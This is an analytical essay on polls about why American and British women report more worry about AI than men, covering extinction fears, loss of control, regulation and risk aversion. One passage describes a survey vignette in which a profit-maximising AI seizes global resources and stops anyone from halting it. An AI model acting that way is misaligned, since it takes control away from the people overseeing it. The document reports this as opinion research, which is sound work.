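Gaps in percentage points can mislead when an answer is rare. If only 13% of men are excited, women can't trail them by more than 13 points, however concerned women are. A simple model avoids this problem by assuming that men's feelings about AI form a bell curve running from excitement to concern. People beyond a cut-off at one end answer "more excited", and those beyond a cut-off at the other end answer "more concerned". In the model, women's feelings form the same curve, shifted a quarter of a standard deviation towards concern.

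With the cut-offs set to match the men's answers in June 2025, the model predicts that 55% of women will be more concerned than excited and about 8% more excited than concerned, which matches Pew's results. A larger shift, of about 0.4 standard deviations, gives figures close to the AI Policy Institute's. Women's lower excitement on these questions reflects their position further along the same scale as men, rather than a separate difference.

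No single shift accounts for the difference between men's and women's answers to Pew's question about AI's effect on society. A shift large enough to raise negative answers from men's 36% to women's 43% would lower positive answers only from men's 22% to 17%, but the actual figure for women was 11%. Leaving out the people who weren't sure narrows the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Women's greater concern therefore doesn't fully explain their reluctance to predict a good outcome.

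A person can feel uneasy about AI without predicting that it will make society worse, so questions about feelings and questions about forecasts need different baselines. The gap between women and men on whether extinction worries them should be compared with the 10-point gap in concern, and the gap on whether AI will turn out badly should be compared with the 7-point gap in expected harm. Someone who compared an extinction forecast with the AI Policy Institute's 18-point gap could mistake a difference in wording for something specific to catastrophe.

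### Questions on which men and women agree

Men and women gave nearly the same answers to some questions in Pew's June 2025 survey. In each group, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Kennedy and colleagues also found that 62% of men and 60% of women wanted more control. At least by this measure, women's greater concern evidently doesn't come from feeling more powerless than men do.

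The survey also asked whether people had heard AI described as a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Similar shares of men (37%) and women (35%) thought its importance had been understated, but more men (26%) than women (17%) thought it had been exaggerated. This counts somewhat against the view that men in general are easily carried away by AI. It is weak evidence about catastrophe narratives, though, because the question didn't separate exaggerated dangers from exaggerated benefits.

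### Has the gap changed?

American women were already less enthusiastic about AI than men before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* analyses a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, in which 22% of men and 13% of women were more excited than concerned. Some of the gap remained after the analysts controlled for party, education, race and ethnicity, but Pew doesn't say how much.

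The 2021 survey also suggests that much of the gap isn't specific to AI. In that survey, 42% of women said that technology as a whole had had a mostly positive effect on society, compared with 54% of men. That 12-point gap is about as large as the 2026 gap in optimism about AI. The gaps were wider for some uses of AI. A computer program that diagnosed medical problems would have concerned 43% of women and 27% of men, while driverless cars seemed a good idea for society to 17% of women and 37% of men.

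Excitement has since fallen among both men and women. The gap narrowed from 9 points in 2021 to 5 in 2025, but in both years women were about three-fifths as likely as men to be mainly excited. The comparison is imperfect because the question's wording changed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that the 2021 question described AI as computer programs designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech and pictures. Later surveys dropped this description, which may have made AI sound less threatening in 2021 than the systems people now read about.

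Pew repeated the question with 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found 52% more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) splits the answers by age but not by gender, so Pew's latest figures for men and women on this question are from June 2025. Those figures may have changed since, because the concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% in a single year, after being 31% in 2021. If concern rose by different amounts among young women and young men, the overall gender gap will have changed too.

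### Britain and other countries

In Britain, too, women worry more than men. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that in a spring 2025 survey, 47% of women and 32% of men in the United Kingdom were more concerned than excited. A national sample of ordinary size can't show that this 15-point gap is larger than the American one, because with about 1,200 respondents the difference between the two countries' gaps would be 5 ± 6 points, even before allowing for the British weighting.

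A second British survey measured hope and worry separately. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits, and about 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least about 47% agreed with both. A question that makes people choose between excitement and concern can capture such mixed feelings only through a middle option.

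Enock and Margetts then compared men with everyone else, nearly all of whom were women, after adjusting for age, education, politics and regular chatbot use. Men's odds of being worried (the share who are worried divided by the share who aren't) were 0.71 times those of the rest. In a sample where 70% are worried, that is a gap of about 7 percentage points. Men's odds of being enthusiastic were 1.28 times those of the rest, a gap of about 4 points.

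In this survey the worry gap is at least as large as the enthusiasm gap, although the two estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence. Agreement bias alone can't explain the pattern. If women simply agreed with statements more readily than men, they would have agreed more often with both, but they were less likely than men to say they were enthusiastic.

The sample may not represent Britain as a whole. The participants were volunteers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and 93% of them had used a large language model. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that the participants are probably more comfortable online than most people. The results could therefore overstate overall enthusiasm. They could also distort the gender gap if the women who join Prolific differ from other women more than the men who join differ from other men.

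The widest comparison comes from the same spring 2025 survey, for which Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) combined American data with interviews of 28,333 adults in 24 other countries. In *How People Around the World View AI*, they report that women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned "in many countries". The wording in the chapter with the British figures is "some countries", and neither passage mentions a country where men were more concerned. Women's greater worry is therefore common, but Pew doesn't claim it is universal.

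A country without a reported gap may still have one. The foreign samples averaged about 1,180 people, so a gap had to reach roughly 6 points to be distinguishable from chance, and weighting raised that threshold. The gap in percentage points also tends to be smaller where few people are concerned. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans. If South Korean men and women differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, as Americans do, the gap there would be about 6 points instead of 10, and Pew could easily have missed it.

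The gap in concern between South Korea and the United States is 34 points, more than twice the British gender gap. This gives only limited support to critics who blame Western philosophy for fear of AI. Italy and Greece were among the most concerned countries, but so was Brazil, and Germany and Sweden were only slightly more concerned than Japan. The figures also measure concern about AI in daily life, and people who are relaxed about chatbots could still fear superintelligence.

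### Which harm people have in mind

The same difficulty affects every figure for general worry about AI, because respondents decide for themselves what to worry about. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of American adults who rated the risks of AI for society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections. One teacher feared that children would no longer develop curiosity or learn to solve problems for themselves. Another 18% mentioned the effect on accurate information, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

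Only 17% gave a reason to do with people's ability to control AI, or about 10% of all adults. Not everyone in that group meant machines that escape human control. A man in his sixties wrote that society would be too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology, which is a complaint about governments as much as about AI. Job loss is another possible reason for worry. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

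Kennedy and colleagues don't break these reasons down by gender, and we can't infer the breakdown from the overall gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of men and 8% of women worry mainly about losing control of AI, while 33% of men and 47% of women worry mainly about something else. The totals are 45% and 55%, the shares that Pew found to be more concerned than excited. Women would worry more than men about AI but less about catastrophe, as the appeal version predicts. But if 8% of men and 12% of women worried mainly about losing control, and 37% of men and 43% of women about something else, the totals would be the same and the appeal version would be wrong.

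## Measuring fear of extinction and loss of control

Pollsters can remove this ambiguity by naming the harm. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asked 1,132 adult citizens the same question in March 2025, and the crosstab for that poll breaks down the answers by gender.

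### Fear of extinction

| Concern that AI will end the human race, March 2025 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 14% | 14% |
| Somewhat concerned | 22% | 23% |
| Not very concerned | 32% | 22% |
| Not at all concerned | 20% | 23% |
| Not sure | 12% | 18% |

In total, 37% of women and 36% of men were concerned. After weighting, the gap is 1 ± 8 points, so the share of women who are concerned could be up to 9 points higher than the share of men, or up to 7 points lower. The appeal version of the male-fantasy claim predicts that a larger share of men will be concerned. The poll shows no sign of that, although it can't rule out a modest difference in that direction.

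When the same poll asked people how they felt about advances in AI, 52% of women and 41% of men ticked "concerned". Women's lead was 11 points on general concern but only 1 point on extinction. That 10-point drop is only about as large as its margin of error, so it is weak support for the argument a critic could make that catastrophe particularly appeals to men. The margin would be 11 points if different people had answered the two questions, and is probably a little smaller because the same people answered both.

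The two questions also differ in form, since people could tick any feelings that applied in one but rated their level of concern in the other. YouGov used the same concern scale for 15 other possible results of AI, so these are a fairer comparison with extinction. The table shows ten of them alongside extinction.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned: men, women | Very or somewhat concerned: men, women |
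|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 57%, 59% | 85%, 84% |
| Loss of privacy | 49%, 57% | 81%, 84% |
| Political propaganda | 50%, 54% | 77%, 78% |
| Replacement of jobs | 44%, 52% | 76%, 78% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 43%, 50% | 78%, 79% |
| Dependence on technology | 39%, 50% | 80%, 80% |
| Power of technology companies | 43%, 42% | 79%, 69% |
| Harmful weapons | 38%, 46% | 68%, 72% |
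| Reinforcement of social biases | 33%, 36% | 67%, 61% |
| Worse mental health | 28%, 38% | 65%, 65% |
| End of the human race | 14%, 14% | 36%, 37% |

Across all 15 harms, an average of 76% of men and 75% of women were very or somewhat concerned. By this measure, women were no more worried than men even about ordinary harms, so the fact that they were no more worried about extinction needs no special explanation. Women were more worried only by the share who were very concerned, which averaged 48% for women and 42% for men.

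On extinction, the poll found no gap even in the strongest answer, with 14% of both men and women very concerned. The bell-curve model used earlier for general concern predicts a small gap. There, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations turns men's 42% into women's 48%. The same shift would turn men's 14% on extinction into nearly 18% for women. Extinction may be an exception to women's greater worry, but the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, so the poll is too small to show it.

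Men and women ranked the harms in much the same order, with deepfakes first, privacy and propaganda next, and extinction last by a wide margin. If critics are right that women have more pressing worries than the end of the world, the same is true of most men.

The share who were very concerned was higher among women than men by the widest margins on dependence on technology, mental health, and the loss of human creativity and drive. These are not the harms that critics mention most often. The gap on bias was only 3 points, and a quarter of women weren't sure whether bias concerned them. More men than women were at least somewhat concerned about the power of technology companies. YouGov didn't ask separately about harms aimed at women, such as sexual deepfakes, so its list can't show how women rank those against extinction.

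### What people mean when they say they are concerned

Answers to a question about concern reflect both how likely people think extinction is and how much the thought upsets them. In YouGov's follow-up poll in April 2023, for example, 46% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Those answers are inconsistent as estimates of risk. YouGov's explanation was that people find a danger more plausible once a pollster names a cause.

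In August 2025 YouGov asked about likelihood instead, having 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were picked by 16% of men and 17% of women. More men than women picked an asteroid (27% to 17%), and slightly more picked an alien invasion (4% to 1%). If a male taste for spectacular destruction drove fear of AI, we would expect more men than women to pick AI, as they did asteroids. But the question measures only which causes people think are more likely than others, so someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still have picked AI.

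Fewer women than men expect AI to become more intelligent than people, as the usual catastrophe narratives assume. In the March 2025 poll, 66% of men and 55% of women thought that it already was or was likely to become so. Most of the difference came from uncertainty, as 21% of women and 12% of men weren't sure, while nearly equal shares thought it unlikely. If everyone who feared extinction also expected AI to surpass people, then 55% of the men who expected this would fear extinction (36 of every 66), compared with 67% of the women (37 of every 55). That assumption is too strong, since people can imagine an AI less intelligent than people starting a nuclear war. But women's doubts about AI's future abilities could hide a greater readiness to fear AI if it does become that capable.

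Men were more likely than women to agree with one statement about extinction risk. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) asked 2,000 adult citizens about the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement in June 2023, a few days after its release. It found that 60% of men and 50% of women agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The margin of error on that 10-point gap is only about 5 points, even after accounting for weighting.

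But 33% of women and 21% of men weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, men were about as likely as women to take the alarmed position (75% of men and 74% of women agreed). A critic could reply that catastrophe narratives appeal to men by getting them interested enough to have an opinion. Women were also more often unsure about AI's effects on society, though, so their uncertainty isn't specific to extinction.

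All these splits were measured before the public argument about extinction was at its most intense. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% in June 2025. If the whole increase had come from one gender, that gender's share would have risen by about 12 points, enough to create a clear gap in either direction. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

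Poll results on extinction have also swung sharply within age groups. In April 2023 YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. In March 2025 the figures were 27% for adults under 30 and 35% for those 65 and over. Opt-in panels like YouGov's are least accurate for young adults, so some of this swing may come from the samples. Such swings are a reason to be careful about inferring a gender gap, or the absence of one, from a single poll.

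### A study of 16 concerns

Concern about superintelligence is closer to the subject of catastrophe narratives than concern about AI in general is. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study for the website Clearer Thinking that covered both. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

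Superintelligence ranked thirteenth among people's worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI itself ranked below superintelligence. Gradually ceding control to AI ranked seventh, so people seemed to worry more about a slow loss of control than about a superintelligent machine. Many neighbouring items were too close to rank reliably.

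Women were slightly more concerned than men on average across the 16 items, even after the researchers controlled for traits including age, education, politics, income and religion. For individual items, Travis M. lists a link with gender only for autonomous weapons and inequality, which both worried women more, and lists none for superintelligence.

We can't conclude that men and women feared superintelligence equally, because the list includes only correlations stronger than 0.15. In groups of equal size, a gap of *d* standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of *d*/√(*d*² + 4). For the quarter of a standard deviation that separates women from men in Pew's question about concern, this gives

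0.25/√(0.0625 + 4) ≈ 0.12

A gender gap on superintelligence as large as Pew's gap in general concern would therefore have been too small to make the list. The two correlations that made the list were both 0.17, with 95% intervals from 0.07 to 0.26, so even these may not differ from the correlation for superintelligence.

The study is more informative about whether fear of catastrophe leads people to neglect present harms. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying tendency to worry accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who feared superintelligence more also tended to be more concerned about bias, inequality and job loss. At least among ordinary people, fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to displace concern about present harms, though it could still do so in ministries and foundations.

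The researchers also ran the kind of experiment needed to test the appeal version properly. They gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and 203 a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description was a short catastrophe story about an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible, which might take over every resource on the planet and prevent anyone from stopping it. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

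The study is too small to compare the effect of the superintelligence text on men with its effect on women. It has only about 100 people for each combination of gender and text, and if ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error on the comparison would be

2 × 1.2 × √(4/100) ≈ 0.5 points

That is more than three times the average effect of the longer descriptions. A study would need several thousand participants to detect a difference between men and women as small as that effect.

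### Losing control

Men and women agreed at similar rates with the three statements about control in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 474 men and 533 women, all likely voters from opt-in panels. The table shows their answers to these statements and six policy questions from the same poll. The last two columns show the gap, women's support minus men's, with and without the people who weren't sure.

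| Position | Men: for, against, not sure | Women: for, against, not sure | Gap | Gap without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address | 84%, 8%, 8% | 83%, 5%, 11% | −1 | +3 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 83%, 10%, 7% | 82%, 5%, 13% | −1 | +5 |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 87%, 7%, 7% | 85%, 5%, 10% | −2 | +2 |
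| A temporary ban rather than no regulation | 58%, 26%, 16% | 68%, 10%, 22% | +10 | +18 |
| A temporary ban rather than mandatory guardrails | 21%, 70%, 9% | 21%, 62%, 17% | 0 | +2 |
| Mandatory guardrails rather than no regulation | 80%, 10%, 11% | 76%, 7%, 18% | −4 | +3 |
| Safety review, as for new drugs, rather than light oversight | 65%, 27%, 8% | 71%, 14%, 15% | +6 | +13 |
| A formal safety review before release | 69%, 21%, 10% | 61%, 18%, 20% | −8 | +1 |
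| Shared international safety standards | 62%, 24%, 14% | 48%, 28%, 24% | −14 | −9 |

On the statements about control, fewer women than men agreed, but fewer also disagreed, so which group looks more worried depends on whether we count the undecided. Men agreed more often by a point or two among all respondents, while women agreed more often by 2 to 5 points among people with an opinion. The poll's printed margin of error is 4.2 points for the full sample, but the margin for a gap between men and women at these levels of agreement is about 5 or 6 points, so none of these gaps clearly differs from zero.

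The same voters differed by 18 points in general concern, with women more concerned. The gap on losing control of AI was smaller, but when nearly everyone agrees with a statement, even a real difference in attitude produces only a small gap. On the bell-curve model, the 18-point gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations. Of the men with an opinion, 91% agreed that losing control is a serious risk for Congress to address. The same shift would put women at about 97%, and the actual figure was 94%. The poll therefore can't show whether women fear loss of control only as much as men do or considerably more.

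The wording made agreement easy. The statement about losing control combines two claims, that "there is a serious risk" and that Congress should address it. This leaves no clear answer for people who doubt the risk but want Congress to watch AI companies, or who fear the risk but distrust Congress. The other two statements describe precautions, and a person can want an off switch on a powerful machine without expecting to need it.

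The institute asked people only whether they agreed with the three statements about control and gave no opposing argument, although elsewhere in the poll it gave arguments for and against a policy or asked people to choose between alternatives. Agreement bias could therefore have raised the figures for both genders.

The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also has an interest in the result, since it favours AI regulation. It published these findings under the title *The AI Safety Majority*. That is a reason to discount the 80-odd per cent agreement, but it matters less for the comparison between men and women, because both read the same sentences. Still, if leading wording pushes both towards 90% agreement, the gap between them can only be small.

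These results count against the strong form of the appeal version, that fear of losing control is mainly a male preoccupation. Even allowing for the wording, 83% of women probably wouldn't agree with a statement that most of them saw as a male fantasy. But questions that nearly everyone answers the same way provide little evidence against the weaker claim that the idea appeals somewhat more to men.

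### Bans, pauses and rules

Women's largest lead over men in the table is in support for banning the development of AI more powerful than today's until research shows it would be safe. Women chose the ban over no regulation by 68% to 10%, and men by 58% to 26%. Excluding undecided respondents, 87% of women and 69% of men chose the ban.

When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory guardrails as the alternative, support for the ban fell to 21% among both men and women, so the earlier result doesn't mean that women want a ban more than men do. Women were mainly rejecting the absence of rules. The institute read the result the same way for voters as a whole, describing it as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" more than a call for prohibition. Both figures are needed, because the 68% alone would overstate women's fear of advanced AI and the 21% alone would miss how few women want to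 leave it unregulated.

The form of the question affected answers about other policies in a similar way. Women were more likely than men to choose strict oversight over light oversight, but men were more supportive when the institute asked about a single proposal. For example, 71% of women and 65% of men preferred a review like that for new drugs to light oversight, yet 61% of women and 69% of men supported a formal safety review before release. Most of this reversal comes from uncertainty. Women more often answered "not sure" to both questions, but only the first question showed how few of them wanted light oversight. Among people with an opinion, 77% of both women and men supported the formal review.

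International standards are an exception. Men were more likely than women to support them (62% to 48%), and leaving out the undecided reduces the gap from 14 points to 9. Education explains little of it. 44% of men and 31% of women had at least a bachelor's degree, and graduates were 15 points more supportive than other voters, so the difference in education would produce a gap of about 2 points (0.13 × 15). Party doesn't explain it either, because women were more likely than men to be Democrats, who supported the standards more than Republicans did.

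The question about standards mentioned loss of control and bioweapons, but also foreign influence over US companies and competition with China. Women's lower support could reflect doubts about foreign governments rather than about the danger. Opinions on a treaty are poor evidence of how much someone fears AI, even when the results favour women.

In YouGov's June 2023 poll, 59% of women and 53% of men supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while 14% of women and 27% of men opposed it. Among people with an opinion, 81% of women and 66% of men were in favour, a gap of 15 points. In the same poll, women and men with an opinion were almost equally likely to say that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Women's support for a pause therefore probably has other sources as well, such as worries about jobs or a general sense that AI is moving too fast.

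Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults that April to repeat and extend YouGov's work. Like YouGov, it found women more supportive than men of a pause on AI research. Women were also more supportive of federal regulation modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines.

Women are about as likely as men to want more regulation of AI in general, but they tend to want a larger increase. In March 2025 YouGov found that 71% of men and 70% of women wanted more regulation, but 47% of women and 34% of men wanted "much more". A news report that gave only the combined totals would miss this difference.

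### From a group's makeup to a rate of belief

Some surveys report the gender makeup of the people who hold an opinion instead of the share of men and of women who hold it. One is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute in late September and early October. It defined superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

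The survey classed 16% of adults as "bought in", meaning that they thought companies should develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. This group was 66% male. A careless reader could take that to mean that 66% of men are content with the way companies are developing superhuman AI. To find the actual share, we multiply the size of the group by the male share of it, then divide by the male share of all adults, which is about 49%:

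Men: (0.66 × 16%)/0.49 ≈ 22%

Women: (0.34 × 16%)/0.51 ≈ 11%

Men are twice as likely as women to be content, but nearly four in five men are not. The gender makeup of a group determines the ratio between the men's and women's rates, but the gap between those rates also depends on the group's size. If the group had been 66% male but had contained 60% of all adults, men would still have been twice as likely to belong to it, but the rates would have been about 81% and 40%, a gap of 41 points instead of 11.

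The same calculation works for the survey's other groups. The largest group, which Bryson Gillette calls "not bought in", thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or should be built only after someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults | Male share of the group | Rate among men | Rate among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in | 16% | 66% | 22% | 11% |
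| Ambiguous | 16% | 59% | 19% | 13% |
| Not bought in | 64% | 45% | 59% | 69% |

The "not bought in" group contains only slightly more women than men, but the rates at which women and men belong to it differ by 10 points, nearly as much as the 11-point gap for the more lopsided "bought in" group. The makeup can look fairly even despite that gap because a large group can't be very lopsided unless nearly everyone of one gender belongs to it. The rates are approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but rounding can't account for gaps of this size.

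The survey also asked the same people about expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, so we can test the appeal version without comparing different polls. For expert-level AI, 56% of adults were not bought in, and 56% of those were women, which works out at 50% of men and 61% of women. If catastrophe narratives appealed mainly to men, we would expect the share not bought in to rise more among men than among women when the question changed to the superhuman AI those narratives describe. It rose by about 9 points among men and 8 among women, so the gap stayed almost the same.

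This is some evidence against the appeal version, but it concerns caution more than fear of extinction. In the survey, 66% of adults said possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 65% said the same about the replacement of human decision-making, and 65% about the concentration of power in whoever created the technology. Women who want proof of safety may be worried about any of these risks.

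In the survey, similar shares of men (68%) and women (66%) also expected someone to develop superhuman AI, so women's greater resistance doesn't come from thinking it more likely to arrive. Men and women differed more in their preferred remedies. An immediate pause until companies prove that AI is safe was among women's three most popular approaches but not among men's, whose favourite was to regulate AI like software. The description that respondents read may have encouraged caution. They read that AI might take only months or weeks to go from expert-level to superhuman, and that critics warned of "extreme risks" while supporters promised enormous benefits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had reason to welcome cautious answers, but men and women read the same description.

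## Explaining why women report more worry

Women may worry more about AI than men do because they are more averse to risk, stand to lose more at work, see more harm to other people, or know less about the technology. Several of these can be true at once, so it is useful to ask how much of the gap each one explains.

We can roughly estimate how much of the gender gap in worry a trait explains by multiplying two differences. Suppose a trait is 10 percentage points more common among women than among men, and people with the trait are 30 percentage points more likely to worry than people without it. The trait then accounts for 0.10 × 30 = 3 points of the gap. Even a trait strongly associated with worry explains little of the gap if it is about equally common among men and women.

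### Risk aversion

Risk aversion is preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues tested it as an explanation for women's greater worry about AI in a paper published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* that their 3,049 participants came from YouGov's opt-in panel in the United States and Canada. Caltech dates the survey to November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out.

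The researchers offered a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average, so anyone who takes the sure money is risk-averse by definition. More women than men chose the guaranteed $1,000.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* gives the averages as 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men, both slightly below the scale's midpoint of 5. The gap is 0.49 points, or 11% of the men's average. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reported this as women being "about 11% more likely" to think the risks greater, but a difference between average ratings doesn't show how many people of either gender held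 that view.

Half a point is a modest gap. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which would be ordinary for a scale of this length, women and men would differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pew's figures on concern fit a similar gap, a quarter of a standard deviation.

Among people who chose the gamble, men and women rated AI's risks about equally. The gap appeared only among those who took the sure money. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation, that women worry more only because more of them are risk-averse. If that were true, risk-averse men and risk-averse women should give similar ratings. The size of the gap is also hard to explain this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of women and 65% of men took the $1,000. To produce the whole 0.49-point gap, risk-averse people would have to rate AI's risks 0.49/0.15 ≈ 3.3 points higher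 than gamblers do, which is a very large difference on this scale.

The lottery may be too crude a measure of risk aversion, because one question sorts everyone into just two groups. The women who took the $1,000 may be more risk-averse than the men who did. Someone who would settle for $600 dislikes gambling much more than someone who would settle for no less than $950, but both take the $1,000. Offering a series of choices would distinguish them. The finding about gamblers is also less precise than the overall gap between women and men. With the invented shares, about 300 women and 525 men would have gambled, and the margin of error on the difference between their ratings would be nearly 0.4 points before weighting.

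Economists also disagree about how much more risk-averse women are. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) combined data on about 7,000 people from 54 studies that used the same test, a series of choices between pairs of lotteries. Fewer than 10% of the studies found a gender difference, and the difference in the combined data was very small. Across other tests, Filippin and Crosetto found that gender differences tended to appear when one option was completely safe. Magistro and colleagues included such an option, the guaranteed $1,000, so they may have measured a taste for certainty more than a general dislike of risk.

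Risk aversion is a preference, not a forecast. Everyone who faces the lottery knows that the chance of winning is 50%, so a woman who takes the $1,000 and a man who gambles agree on the odds. If risk aversion explains part of the gap on AI, that part reflects how much people mind a bad outcome, even if they agree on how likely it is.

A writer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review rejects the label and calls women "risk aware", arguing that they often see flaws in systems they didn't build. The lottery question gives the odds, so there are no hidden risks to notice, but nobody knows the odds for AI. A woman who notices more ways for an AI system to fail would give the same worried rating as a woman who minds failure more, so a single rating can't distinguish them.

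### When job gains are certain

Magistro and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment. Participants read about a company considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Women and men supported adoption about equally when that chance was 100%. When it was 30%, average support on a five-point scale was 2.63 among women and 2.98 among men, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*.

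This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers set the odds themselves. It also counts against the idea that women simply dislike AI, since a guarantee about jobs closed the gap. In an interview with Northeastern Global News, Magistro attributed the gap to "aversion to uncertainty".

The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because lowering the chance of job gains changes two things at once. Imagine that the company will either gain 100 jobs or lose 100. When gains are certain, the expected result is 100 more jobs. With a 30% chance of gains it is

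0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40

or 40 fewer jobs. People who read the 30% version faced a worse prospect as well as a less certain one. Women's support could have fallen further because they mind job losses more, even if they mind uncertainty no more than men do.

A researcher could separate the two by comparing a guaranteed gain of 20 jobs with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 100. Both average a gain of 20 jobs, so only the uncertainty differs. If women's support fell more than men's between the guaranteed gain and the gamble, Magistro's interpretation would be much stronger.

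Views on regulation followed a similar pattern. Women's support for government intervention rose when job losses looked more likely, while men's hardly changed. Women's answers depended more than men's on what they read about the consequences, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed hostility to the technology.

The experiment concerns generative AI and employment at one company, and participants read nothing about extinction or loss of control. The gap between men and women closes when jobs are safe, but it might remain when people are asked about risks to humanity's survival. Researchers could adapt the design by varying the stated chance that a superintelligent system would remain under human control. If men and women were equally supportive at 100% and women's support fell faster as the chance decreased, the same caution would explain their answers about catastrophe.

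The Brighter Side of News reports that when the researchers asked an open question about AI's risks, more women than men mentioned malicious uses, misinformation and loss of control over the technology. If that holds up, it is some evidence against the version of the male-fantasy claim in which catastrophe appeals mainly to men. But the article gives no figures, and "loss of control" can mean many things short of disaster. The question about benefits produced a clearer result. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were.

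### Exposure at work

AI doesn't seem to threaten women's jobs more than men's overall, so job risk probably doesn't explain why women worry more. The OECD reports that women and men work in occupations with roughly the same exposure to AI. Women hold a disproportionate share of clerical jobs, which are highly exposed, but men hold more of the science, engineering and chief executive posts, which are the most exposed.

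Exposure can mean that AI helps with a job or that it replaces the worker, and women may be worse placed on the second measure. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* cites an index from the International Labour Organization in which the jobs most exposed to generative AI account for 9.6% of women's employment in high-income countries and 3.5% of men's. That is a large ratio but a difference of only about 6 points. If people in those jobs were 30 points more likely than others to worry about AI, the difference would add

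0.061 × 30 ≈ 1.8 points

to the gender gap among workers, and less among all adults, since many don't have jobs. Pew's gap in concern in June 2025 was 10 points.

Magistro and colleagues mainly used education as a stand-in for exposure, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. People without a degree rated AI as riskier. But women gave higher risk ratings than men at each level of education, and Fortune (2026) reports that the same was true whether AI complemented their jobs or threatened to automate them. Among risk-averse people, exposure was associated with a slightly larger increase in worry for men than for women. We would expect the reverse if women's worry came mainly from their jobs.

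Women don't always report more anxiety than men when asked directly about job loss, either. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men and women on nine scales, with 1,151 participants. Men scored slightly higher on anxiety about being replaced at work (2.95 against 2.83). Women scored higher on fear of a "cybernetic revolt" (3.10 against 2.95), which is unusual because that fear is close to a catastrophe narrative.

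That last difference is the opposite of what we would expect if a fear of rebellious machines were typically male. But it is small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.01 to 0.29), and with nine comparisons, a result that only just excludes zero could easily be chance. It is too weak to show that women fear a machine uprising more, but it doesn't support the idea that men do.

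### Harm to other people

People can worry about AI without expecting to suffer from it themselves. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue that women use generative AI less partly because they take its harms to society more seriously. They analysed 9,172 responses from the 2023 and 2024 waves of a British government survey. Across both waves, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

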